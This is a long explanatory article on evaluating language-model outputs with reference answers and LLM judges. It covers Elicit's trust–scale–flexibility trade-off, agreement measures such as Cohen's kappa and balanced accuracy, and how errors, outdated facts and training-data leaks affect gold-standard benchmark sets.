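# Gold-standard answers and meta-evaluated LLM judges: trust, scale and flexibility in evaluating language models

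## Reference answers, LLM judges and the checking of judges

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes answers to questions and instructions. People who build products on such models need to know how often the answers are good, and to check again whenever they change the model, its instructions or the code around it. The most direct way is to read the answers by hand, but this is too slow for a team that changes its product every week and would have to reread several hundred answers each time. Many teams therefore use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers.

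An LLM judge may be as unreliable as the system it grades. Developers have two main ways to address this. They can write a correct answer to each question in advance, called a reference answer, and have the judge compare the system's answer with it. Or they can let the judge grade without reference answers and have people grade a sample of the same answers to see how often the judge is right. Checking an evaluator this way is called meta-evaluation.

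### Where human work enters

An evaluation has four parts: a question, which may come with a document to read; an answer, which the evaluated system produces; an evaluator, which may be a person, a simple program or an LLM judge; and a verdict, such as pass or fail, a mark out of five, or a choice of the better of two answers. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write evaluation by an LLM judge as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where P is the judge model, x is the item it evaluates, C is the accompanying context (mostly instructions), and E is the verdict. For a reference-based judge, C also includes a reference answer. A reference-free judge gets no reference answer but may still get source material, such as the paper the question is about.

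People can contribute by writing reference answers or by rating the product's answers. Someone writes a reference answer to a question once, and it can then be used to grade every answer that any version of the product gives to that question. A human rating, such as a pass or four out of five, applies only to the answer the person read. If a later version of the product answers differently, the old rating does not cover the new answer.

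A team that tests ten versions of its product on 200 questions collects 2,000 answers. If the team writes 200 reference answers and keeps them correct, the judge can compare all 2,000 answers with them, which makes its task easier. If people instead rate 200 of the answers, the team relies on the judge for the other 1,800. Whether the judge's task is easy or hard, the ratings show how often its verdicts match people's, and so how far to believe it on answers that nobody read.

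Researchers use "gold" both for reference answers and for the labels on responses that are used to test judges, which causes confusion. Elicit, a company whose software searches and analyses scientific papers, uses "gold standard" to mean a reference answer in its blog post *Trust at scale*. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, test judges on a "golden set" of prompts and responses, with "gold labels" on the responses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, call human evaluation itself the gold standard. When a team reports testing something against gold data, it helps to check whether the data are reference answers to the questions or labels on the responses.

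Before LLM judges, automatic grading mostly meant comparison with references. The simplest method, exact match, counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string of words as the reference. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of questions about short texts, used this rule and ignored only punctuation and articles. People scored 77.0% under it, mostly because one person would write "monsoon trough" where another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough". BLEU (2002), for translations, and *ROUGE* (2004), for summaries, give partial credit for the words and word sequences that a text shares with one or more human-written versions. Both are fast and cheap, but as Gao and colleagues note, such measures fall short when two texts express the same meaning in different words. Evaluation with LLMs became a research field in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more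 than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The method then spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of those from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when only 43% used human evaluation. About 95% of the papers still report automatic metrics.

### Elicit's trade-off

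*Trust at scale*, credited to Étienne Fortier-Dubois on Elicit's blog and dated 23 July 2024, describes evaluation as a trade-off among scale, trust and flexibility. Scale is how fast, cheap and easy it is to rerun an evaluation after the task changes. Trust is how accurate the evaluation is and how well it matches the task's goals. Flexibility is how easily it adapts to custom tasks, for instance to a wide range of questions.

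According to Elicit, each familiar method falls short on at least one of trust, scale and flexibility. When the company's own staff check outputs against the papers, trust is fairly high, but they have to repeat the work after every change and don't understand some of the science. Domain experts would know more, but they are expensive and hard to find. Elicit also used contractors through the crowdsourcing firm Surge AI, who were cheaper and faster than experts but generally lacked specialised knowledge, and writing instructions for them was tricky. Public benchmarks such as SQuAD are quick to run and trustworthy if well made, but they do not test what Elicit's product does. A company can build its own benchmark, but if ordinary code does the grading, the benchmark can test only what code can check.

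An LLM judge can grade any number of answers to almost any question. On its own it earns little trust, because it is itself a language model, and the reliability of language models is in doubt. The post proposes adding human input at a few well-chosen places, starting with meta-evaluation, which checks the judge. For the highest trust, Elicit also adds reference answers, because without them nothing ties the judge's verdicts to ground truth.

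The case for references is that it is much easier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing than whether one answer is accurate. A judge without a reference has to find the relevant passage in a long paper and understand it, whereas a judge with one only has to compare two short texts, because a person has already done the reading. If the references are high-quality, which the post calls "a big 'if'", Elicit expects this method to be about as trustworthy as hired experts. But it takes time and only suits tasks that clearly have one right answer, so the post rates it "a bit less flexible and scalable" than a judge that has passed meta-evaluation and works without references.

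Both methods on Elicit's final chart include meta-evaluation, so the comparison covers only the benefits and drawbacks of adding reference answers. The post is an engineer's account of one company's practice. It reports no agreement rates, costs per reference or experiments comparing the methods, so the positions on the chart are judgements from experience. Other evidence is needed to establish whether trust, scale and flexibility really trade off against each other.

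### Two examples

Two tasks from the post show much of the difference between the methods. In the first, the system reads a clinical trial and extracts the intervention, meaning what the researchers gave the participants. In the trial, *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled, Crossover Study Examining the Hormonal and Vitality Effects* (Lopresti et al., 2019), overweight men aged 40 to 70 received either a placebo or an extract of ashwagandha, a herb from Ayurvedic medicine.

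Elicit's reference answer is "Ashwagandha extract Withanolide glycosides: 21mg daily for 8 weeks." The answer from its software gives the same extract, dose and duration, but adds a brand name (Shoden beads) and the form of the dose (two 10.5 mg tablets). An exact-match program would mark this answer wrong, but a person would accept it, and an LLM judge should too if its instructions ask whether the core meaning is the same.

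The added details are also true. The trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry describes two Shoden tablets, each containing 10.5 mg of withanolide glycosides, taken once a day for eight weeks. But a judge that sees only the reference cannot verify these details. If the software had written "three tablets of 7 mg each", the total would still be 21 mg and nothing in the answer would contradict the reference. A judge with the full paper could catch the error if it found the right sentence.

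The second task is to summarise a paper's abstract in response to a user's query. Elicit wants the summary to reflect the abstract accurately and be relevant to the query, but does not require specific pieces of information. Two good summaries may select different facts, so a judge that compared one with the other could fail a summary for omitting something it did not need to include. Gao and colleagues make the same point about news: a good summary must be faithful, fluent and complete on the main points, but there is no single correct way to write it. Instead of supplying a reference summary, a developer can have the judge grade using only the abstract and the query, then check its verdicts against human ratings.

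### Using both at once

The extraction task seems to call for references and the summary task for meta-evaluation, but a developer can use both. Giving the judge a reference and checking the judge are independent choices. Elicit writes that meta-evaluation "arguably should" accompany every kind of LLM-based evaluation.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long data analyses, combines reference answers with an LLM judge checked against human grades. The judge compares each answer with a known correct one. The benchmark's creators then had people grade 450 of the same answers, using the same questions, correct answers and instructions as the judge but without seeing its verdicts or reasons.

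| | Judge sees no reference answer | Judge sees a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the judge | A judge reads the ashwagandha paper and the extracted answer and replies yes or no, and the developer takes its word | A judge compares the extracted answer with the reference, and the developer assumes that it compares well |
| People check a sample of its verdicts | Most of the chat grading by Zheng and colleagues; the natural choice for abstract summaries | *LongDS-Bench*; Elicit's data extraction |

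Many papers fall in the top row. Of the 2025 papers that Yang and colleagues examined, 46% used an LLM judge and only 16% explicitly checked one against human evaluation, so roughly two thirds of the papers with a judge gave readers no explicit check of its verdicts. In the top right cell, a judge that has a reference answer can still be too strict about wording or too lenient about a wrong dose, and without human ratings the developer will not find out. This cell is the more tempting of the two because a reference looks like a guarantee.

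Meta-evaluation can also show how much a reference helps a judge. In *RAVEL* (2026), a framework for testing how well models compose text, trained annotators scored model-written texts from 1 to 5. *RAVEL* then paired the texts and measured how often the judge's scores favoured the same text as the annotators' scores. On the end-to-end writing task, the judge agreed with the annotators 92% of the time with its full instructions and 56% without the reference, where guessing would give about 50%. On a fill-in-the-gap task, agreement fell from 88% to 72%. These results come from one judge set-up on one family of tasks, so the size of the drop may not carry over to others. Still, a good example text helped the judge even though no single text was the right one, which suggests that references can be useful for evaluating open-ended writing.

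### Measures of agreement

Suppose people and an LLM judge grade the same 200 answers as pass or fail. The people pass 180. The judge passes 178 of those 180 and 14 of the 20 that the people failed.

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 178 | 14 | 192 |
| Judge: bad | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The agreement rate is the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. Here it is (178 + 6) / 200, or 92%. This is only two percentage points higher than the score of a judge that passed every answer unread, which would be 90% because 90% of the answers are good.

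Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The people pass 90% of answers and the judge passes 96%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the answers and both would reject 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%, so they would agree on 86.8% by luck. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for agreement by chance:

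κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.39

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, which is also what the judge that passes everything gets.

The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, some released as recently as March 2026, on the chat comparisons of Zheng and colleagues. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. All 21 judges had a gap of more than 33 points. Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, and those ties probably explain much of the rest.

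Kappa shows that something is wrong with the judge in the example, but not what. To find out, a developer needs two separate rates. The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 178 of 180, or 98.9%. The true negative rate is the share of bad answers that it rejects, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The judge passes nearly all the good answers, but also most of the bad ones. Elicit gives this fault, a model that answers yes far more often than a person would, as its example of what a meta-evaluation should catch.

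The judge's errors can hide a decline in the product's quality. In the example, the judge rates 96% of answers as good when 90% are. Suppose an update doubles the number of bad answers to 40 out of 200, and the judge's two rates stay the same. The true share of good answers falls ten points to 80%, but the share the judge rates as good falls only three points, to about 93%. A busy team could easily mistake that drop for noise.

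In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs, a task where many different comments can be right. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but overall accuracy can still hide this failure when invalid comments are rare.

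In *LongDS-Bench*, people and the judge agreed on 419 of 450 answers, or 93%, one point more than in the invented example. But this judge passed only 22 of the 238 answers that people called wrong, and rejected 9 of the 212 they called right, which gives a kappa of about 0.86 and a true negative rate of 91%. It therefore caught about nine in ten bad answers, compared with three in ten in the invented example. *LongDS-Bench* sampled equal numbers of answers that the judge had passed and rejected, so these rates might differ on the benchmark as a whole.

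Collot and colleagues stress that kappa, like plain agreement, depends on how common bad answers are. If the example judge's true positive and true negative rates stay fixed but only 1% of the answers are bad, agreement rises to 98% and kappa falls to 0.24. If half are bad, agreement is 64% and kappa is 0.29. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which stays at 64% throughout. They describe a choice between two safety judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% against 75%.

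They also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. This objection holds where the human label is as good as the truth, which is nearly the case for the dose in a drug trial. It is less convincing for summaries, where careful people may rate the same text differently and the human label is one opinion among several. Balanced accuracy is also still imprecise when the sample is small. With only 20 bad answers in the example, a 95% confidence interval for that 30% true negative rate runs from about 15% to 52%.

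All of these figures compare a judge with a particular set of human ratings, so they miss whatever those ratings leave out. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, observe that developers typically finish by correlating their judge with a reference metric they chose themselves, which covers only one aspect of validity. Elicit's definition of trust likewise requires a match with the goals of the task as well as accuracy. If people rated the abstract summaries for accuracy alone, a judge could agree with them on every one even if half the summaries were irrelevant to the user's question.

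## Writing and maintaining gold-standard answers

Reference answers help a judge only if they are correct, and Elicit, in its post on the trade-off, treats their quality as the method's weak point. To make a dependable set, a team chooses questions, has someone who knows the subject write the answers, asks a second person to answer the same questions independently, and resolves the disagreements. The team then has to keep correcting the set for as long as it is in use.

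### Choosing the questions

The questions in a gold standard should resemble the ones users ask. Elicit's gold standard consists of 128 thoroughly vetted answers to questions that its software already asks of papers, such as "Participant count" and "Study design". Elicit used the same set to test a newer tool for systematic reviews, which collect and combine the existing research on one question. This tool writes new questions for each review, which Elicit considers similar but not identical to the old ones. Reusing the set saved work, but the 94% accuracy Elicit reports is for the old questions. That figure is also rough, because with 128 answers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 97%, even if every reference answer is right.

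Question writers left to themselves may write questions far removed from what users want to know. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. They found that about a third of the questions asked for a date, and 119 were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They suspect that the writers' incentives led to this repetition. A writer who finds a kind of question that is hard for models and easy to source can reuse it with another town's name.

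Haas and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 4,326 questions. Most of those they dropped shared a source page with another question, closely resembled another question, relied on sites that restrict AI companies' crawlers, or belonged to an overrepresented type, none of which makes an answer wrong. They then compared sources for the remaining 1,218 and removed another 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources did not support a single answer.

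A reference answer also needs a rule for how close a number must be. SimpleQA required numbers to be right to the last significant figure, so a model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 failed against a reference of 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the reference, which for this question was 8,199 to 8,365. They allowed about 1% or 5% either way for larger quantities but still required an exact match for small counts and fixed values, which made up 44% of the numerical answers. On the same 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5% to 58.4%.

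### Second answers and adjudication

One expert's answers contain more errors than the term "gold standard" suggests. *Evaluating the AI Tool “Elicit” as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) compared manual data extraction with Elicit's on 602 data points from 43 studies, for a review of psychological factors in skin disease. Measured against a consensus answer, the human extraction was 86.7% accurate and Elicit's was 81.4% accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a team had used the human extraction as its reference set, about 80 of the references would have been wrong.

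*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar error rate on a larger scale. In six ongoing reviews, people working without AI extracted 89.0% of 9,341 data elements correctly. People who checked a language model's first draft got 91.0% right and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Most errors were omissions, and major errors affected under 3% of the data with either method. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports far fewer mistakes. Elicit helped the researchers find eight errors in the human-extracted data from seven reviews, an error rate of less than 1%. This is a minimum, because the comparison may have missed other errors.

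The usual remedy is to have a second person answer the same questions. In *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), two health professionals independently read 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology clinical trials and recorded whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients it randomised. A third person settled their disagreements. A single reviewer was right 89.4% of the time on the drug question and 94.6% on the number of patients, compared with 96.3% and 98.3% for the settled answers. The second reader and the adjudicator together removed about two thirds of the errors.

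Language models helped to find errors that remained in the human gold standard. Courvoisier and colleagues ran eight small open models on the same abstracts. When at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold standard, a fourth reviewer rechecked the abstract with access to the models' explanations. The reviewer agreed with the models on 38 of the 88 abstracts rechecked for the drug question. Measured against the corrected answers, combinations of models were more accurate than the human gold standard. When at least four of five models had to agree, their answer on the drug question was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the human gold standard. For the number of patients, the figures were 99.2% and 98.3%.

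The comparison is not quite even, because under the four-of-five rule the models gave no answer on about 13% of the abstracts for the drug question, probably the harder ones, while the people had to answer them all. The fourth reviewer also rechecked only the abstracts on which models and people disagreed, so any mistake they shared still counts as correct. But the 38 corrections fixed real mistakes that two readers and an adjudicator had missed. The two readers had initially disagreed on most of the abstracts where the models challenged the human answer, so abstracts on which readers disagree are good candidates for another look. In the study by Hilkenmeier and colleagues, every data point on which Elicit and the human agreed was correct, which also suggests that an expert's time is best spent on the disagreements.

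Writing out the reasoning behind an answer also helps catch mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors had to submit a full solution with each question, although the graders used only the final answer. In several cases a contributor found a mistake while writing the solution. Contributors could then read each other's questions and solutions, which exposed more errors, some of them major. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every question, and contributors rechecked those of their own questions that no model had solved.

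### What the work costs

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025, is one of the better documented projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. That is $200 per published question, excluding review and repair. At the same price, Elicit's 128 answers would cost about $26,000, though copying a participant count from a paper takes much less expertise than writing a question that the best models get wrong.

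Reviewing a gold-standard set can take more work than its final size suggests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was selected from a larger collection in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, which is about ten expert reviews for every task kept. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) introduces a Japanese set for testing fact-checking systems, in which each reference answer is a verdict on a claim. Nobody had checked these claims before, so three annotators had to verify each one.

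In the hardest subjects, getting a second expert's answer may take as much time as getting the first. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a specialist needs several hours to solve a typical problem and several days for the hardest.

| Reference set | Size | Documented human effort |
|---|---|---|
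| Elicit's gold standard | 128 answers | "Thoroughly vetted"; Elicit gives no hours or pay |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | Nearly 1,000 contributors; $500,000 in prizes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | Three engineers on each of 1,699 candidates |
| Japanese fact-checking set | 1,913 claims | Three annotators per claim |
| FrontierMath, June 2026 version | 338 problems | Hours to days for a specialist to solve each one |

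### Errors that come to light later

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using an AI agent that searches the literature and a group of outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers then checked a health-focused subset themselves and found an 18% error rate. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

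Ríos also blames the exam makers' practice of looking for questions that leading models failed, which concentrates errors. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and a model can solve 90% of the other 950. The rule discards the 855 questions the model solved. It keeps the 95 sound questions the model failed and all 50 with wrong answers, because a right answer never matches a wrong reference. The error rate rises from 5% to 34%. The same effect may account for part of the 12% that Haas and colleagues had to remove, because they had favoured questions that three leading models got wrong when choosing among similar ones.

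Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts assessed each question and answer, several models attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house experts decided whether to accept the item. They accepted only 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged. For another 1,143, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. The last 689 remained uncertain, for instance because experts still disagreed or nobody involved had the right specialism. Fewer answers were wrong than these counts suggest, since some items had a fault only in the accompanying explanation.

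One of the repaired questions was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the larger model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between calculations on a graphics chip. The theoretical answer is exactly 1, so a model that gave it was marked wrong.

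After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score on the text questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40.4% to 48.2%. No model overtook another on the full set. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and passed Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 19.0% to 48.9%. Some of this rise may come from using models to help find the faults, because a wrong reference is easier to notice when several models agree on a different answer. Wrong references were less likely to be found on questions that the models also got wrong.

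FrontierMath needed large repairs even though experts wrote and reviewed its problems. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* puts the original estimate of its error rate at 7% to 10%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time people finished checking in June, the share of problems found to have errors had reached 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

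Errors can also spread from one set to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from exam design to find suspicious items, and traced some wrong labels to older sets such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The makers of the newer sets had assumed the old answers were correct, and sometimes generated many variants from a single item with a wrong answer. A team that builds its references from a public set should therefore recheck the answers.

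### Facts that change

A correct reference answer can become wrong within two years. The 2023 question set SelfAware gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified questions in five well-known sets that have answers that can change over time, then used an automated web search to find the answers as of July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions no longer matched the search results. Depending on the model and the set, 8% to 24% of the models' answers were up to date but were marked wrong because the reference was outdated.

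These figures are probably too high. People who reviewed a sample of the search results judged only about 90% of them accurate. The 64% comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random answers would disagree with the references only about half the time, so it is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of the answers flipped in six years. GPT-4o-mini has most of the highest rates of wrongly failed answers, but it also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so the two may match because the same model produced both. Even if the true rates are half as large, a set of facts that can change needs regular checks.

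One precaution is to date each reference answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* does this for every label, so "correct" means correct on the day the annotators gathered the evidence. The label stays well defined, but it may become outdated, and the set cannot test a system's knowledge of any other date. Elicit's extraction questions are mostly safe from becoming outdated, because the dose in a published trial changes only if the journal corrects the paper. Answers about a company's prices or refund policy are much more likely to change.

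### Leaks into training data

If a model has seen the questions and answers during training, it can repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. The best documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI audited in February 2026. In each task, a model receives a bug report from an open-source project and must fix the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. These tests serve as the reference answer, and like the human-written fixes, they come from public projects that many model developers use as training data.

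OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the fix, so OpenAI used a second judge to check that its questions had not revealed too much.

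The audit also found many faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. In one task, the tests required a function name, "get_annotation", that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed. These flaws made the leak easier to see. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that the task description never mentioned and the software version that introduced it.

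OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An AI-assisted review found 27.4% of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 34.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than the share of sound tasks in either review, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. They could do this because some tests checked too little to reject an incomplete fix.

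Keeping questions private reduces the risk. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions, which Scale Labs says is used to measure how far models have overfitted to the public ones. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, though OpenAI, which funded the project, has access to part of the rest. A company with its own product can usually keep all its references private, which is an advantage over public benchmarks.

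### Questions that become too easy

A set also loses its value when almost every system gets almost every question right. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal paper on Humanity's Last Exam, explains that the exam was made because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. The exam has since become dated too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, recorded 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

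Repairing errors makes this problem worse, because systems score higher once the references are right. On the questions that Haas and colleagues had selected from SimpleQA, removing bad questions and setting new numerical ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6%. Scores before and after such a change are not comparable, so a team that replaces questions should rerun its older systems on the new set.

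When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it reported that models solved under 2% of the problems. It now also runs a test of mathematical problems that were unsolved when it chose them, so there were no reference answers to write. A computer checks the proofs, and by late October 2026 Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved. Such a test works only where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

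A product team has less reason to worry about easy questions than the maker of a public benchmark. A benchmark has to separate the best models from each other, but a product team also wants to know whether a recent change broke something, and a question that every version has answered correctly for a year is still useful for that.

### How wrong references distort a score

Suppose 5% of the references are wrong and a system answers 98% of the questions correctly. Assume that its accuracy is the same on questions with right and wrong references, that the judge compares answers without error, and that none of the system's answers matches a wrong reference. The system can then score only on the other 95% of the questions, so its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%, which is 4.9 points too low because of the wrong references.

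More generally, let e be the share of wrong references, a the system's accuracy on questions with right references, and m the share of wrong references that its answers match. The score is then:

S = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A second system might have the same 98% accuracy where the references are right, but repeat the reference's mistake whenever the reference is wrong. Here m is 1, and the score is 0.931 + 0.05 = 98.1%. Its true accuracy is only 93.1%, because every answer that matches a wrong reference is itself wrong. It therefore outscores the first system, which is more accurate but scores only 93.1%.

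Such a system could have memorised a leaked set, or taken its facts from the same faulty source as the person who wrote the references. It could also be closely related to a model that drafted them. Checking a model's draft saves time, as Gartlehner and colleagues found, but any mistake the checker misses stays in the reference, and related models are more likely to match it. A team that drafts references this way is better off using a model from a different family than the one in its product.

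In real sets, m is usually between 0 and 1. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, models scored between 8% and 20% before the repairs, partly because some of those questions had faulty wording but a correct answer.

If no system matches the wrong references, the errors cannot change which of two systems scores higher on average, and they shrink the gap only slightly. An improvement in true accuracy from 98% to 99% is measured as a rise from 93.1% to about 94.1%. The errors matter more when a team compares a score with a fixed target. If the target is 95%, both versions fail, and the team may spend weeks looking for faults in a product that already meets the target.

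A team can estimate e by having experts recheck a random sample of its references. For example, a listener checked 197 clips from *TamilEOT* (2026), a set of telephone recordings labelled for whether the speaker has finished. This check put the accuracy of the labels at about 97.1%, so a system that scored much higher would have to be repeating the labellers' mistakes. Three of the listener's own verdicts were also wrong.

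## Judging an answer against a reference

The calculation above assumed a judge that compares answers without error. Real judges make errors even when given a correct reference. Some errors come from instructions that don't specify how closely two answers must agree, and others from what the judge model learned in training.

### What the judge receives

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) prints the full prompt for its reference-based judge. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of correctness and adds that the reference answer "is always correct". It then gives the question, the reference and the answer to be judged, with labels marking where each text starts and ends. The judge has to compare the two answers, point out any mistakes and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. It ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect" in double brackets, so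 that a program can extract the verdict. Krumdick and colleagues ran every judgement five times and took the majority verdict.

In one of their questions, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which makes $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of that, so her accounts must also show an accrued expense of $4,875.

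### How close is close enough

Elicit asks its judge whether two answers have the same core meaning. That is a sensible starting point, but it leaves a lot to the judge. The rules that Krumdick and colleagues wrote for their human graders are more specific, and a developer could put similar ones in a judge's prompt:

| How the answer compares with the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It reaches a different final answer or recommendation | Incorrect |
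| It reaches the same final answer, but its intermediate steps disagree | Incorrect |
| It agrees, and adds information that is not obviously wrong | Correct |
| It agrees, apart from rounding or approximate calculation | Correct |
| It agrees, but leaves out something in the reference | The grader decides whether the missing part is crucial, and leans towards "Correct" when unsure |

Under these rules, an answer may add to the reference but may not contradict it. Whether it may leave something out depends on the question. If Elicit's software had extracted 21 mg of ashwagandha a day but omitted the eight-week duration, one grader could pass the answer and another could fail it without either breaking the rules. A developer who needs the duration has to say so in the prompt.

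Numerical references need a stated tolerance, even when experts wrote them. Another of the finance questions asks for a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the value of what secures it. The reference divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gives 33.24%, "or 33% if rounded", but the correct result is 33.26%. A judge that required two matching decimals would fail the correct answer, while one that compared whole percentages would pass it but also pass 33.4%, which could only come from a mistake. Haas and colleagues spared the judge this decision by writing an acceptable range into the numerical references of SimpleQA Verified.

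Longer answers usually need more than two possible scores. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) studied answers to patients' medical questions, with references written by medical professionals. In the prompt for one of their judges, an accurate, appropriate and complete answer gets 1, accurate but incomplete advice gets 0.5, and inaccurate advice gets 0. For the Chinese questions, the prompt asks for factual consistency with at least one reference, because doctors may give the same patient different recommendations, and no answer could match them all.

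A two-way verdict also hides doubt. The human experts who graded answers for *No Free Labels* could choose "Not sure", and the published labels show how often they did. For one GPT-4o answer to a follow-up question about pension plans, one grader chose "Correct" and two chose "Not sure". The LLM judges didn't have that option. They had to pass or fail every answer or, in a second version of the task, choose the more correct of two answers. In that version, Krumdick and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge changed its choice.

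### Why comparing is easier than solving

Suppose a system answers that Abigail's expense for 2023 is $3,000, the amount she paid that year. A judge with the reference can compare this with the correct figure, $7,875, and reject the answer without any knowledge of accounting. Without the reference, the judge in effect has to solve the problem before grading it. It has to take into account that the standard allows a simplified treatment for low-value items such as telephones, that this treatment spreads the cost evenly, and that the lease covers nine months of 2023. If it misses any of these, it may accept a confident wrong answer.

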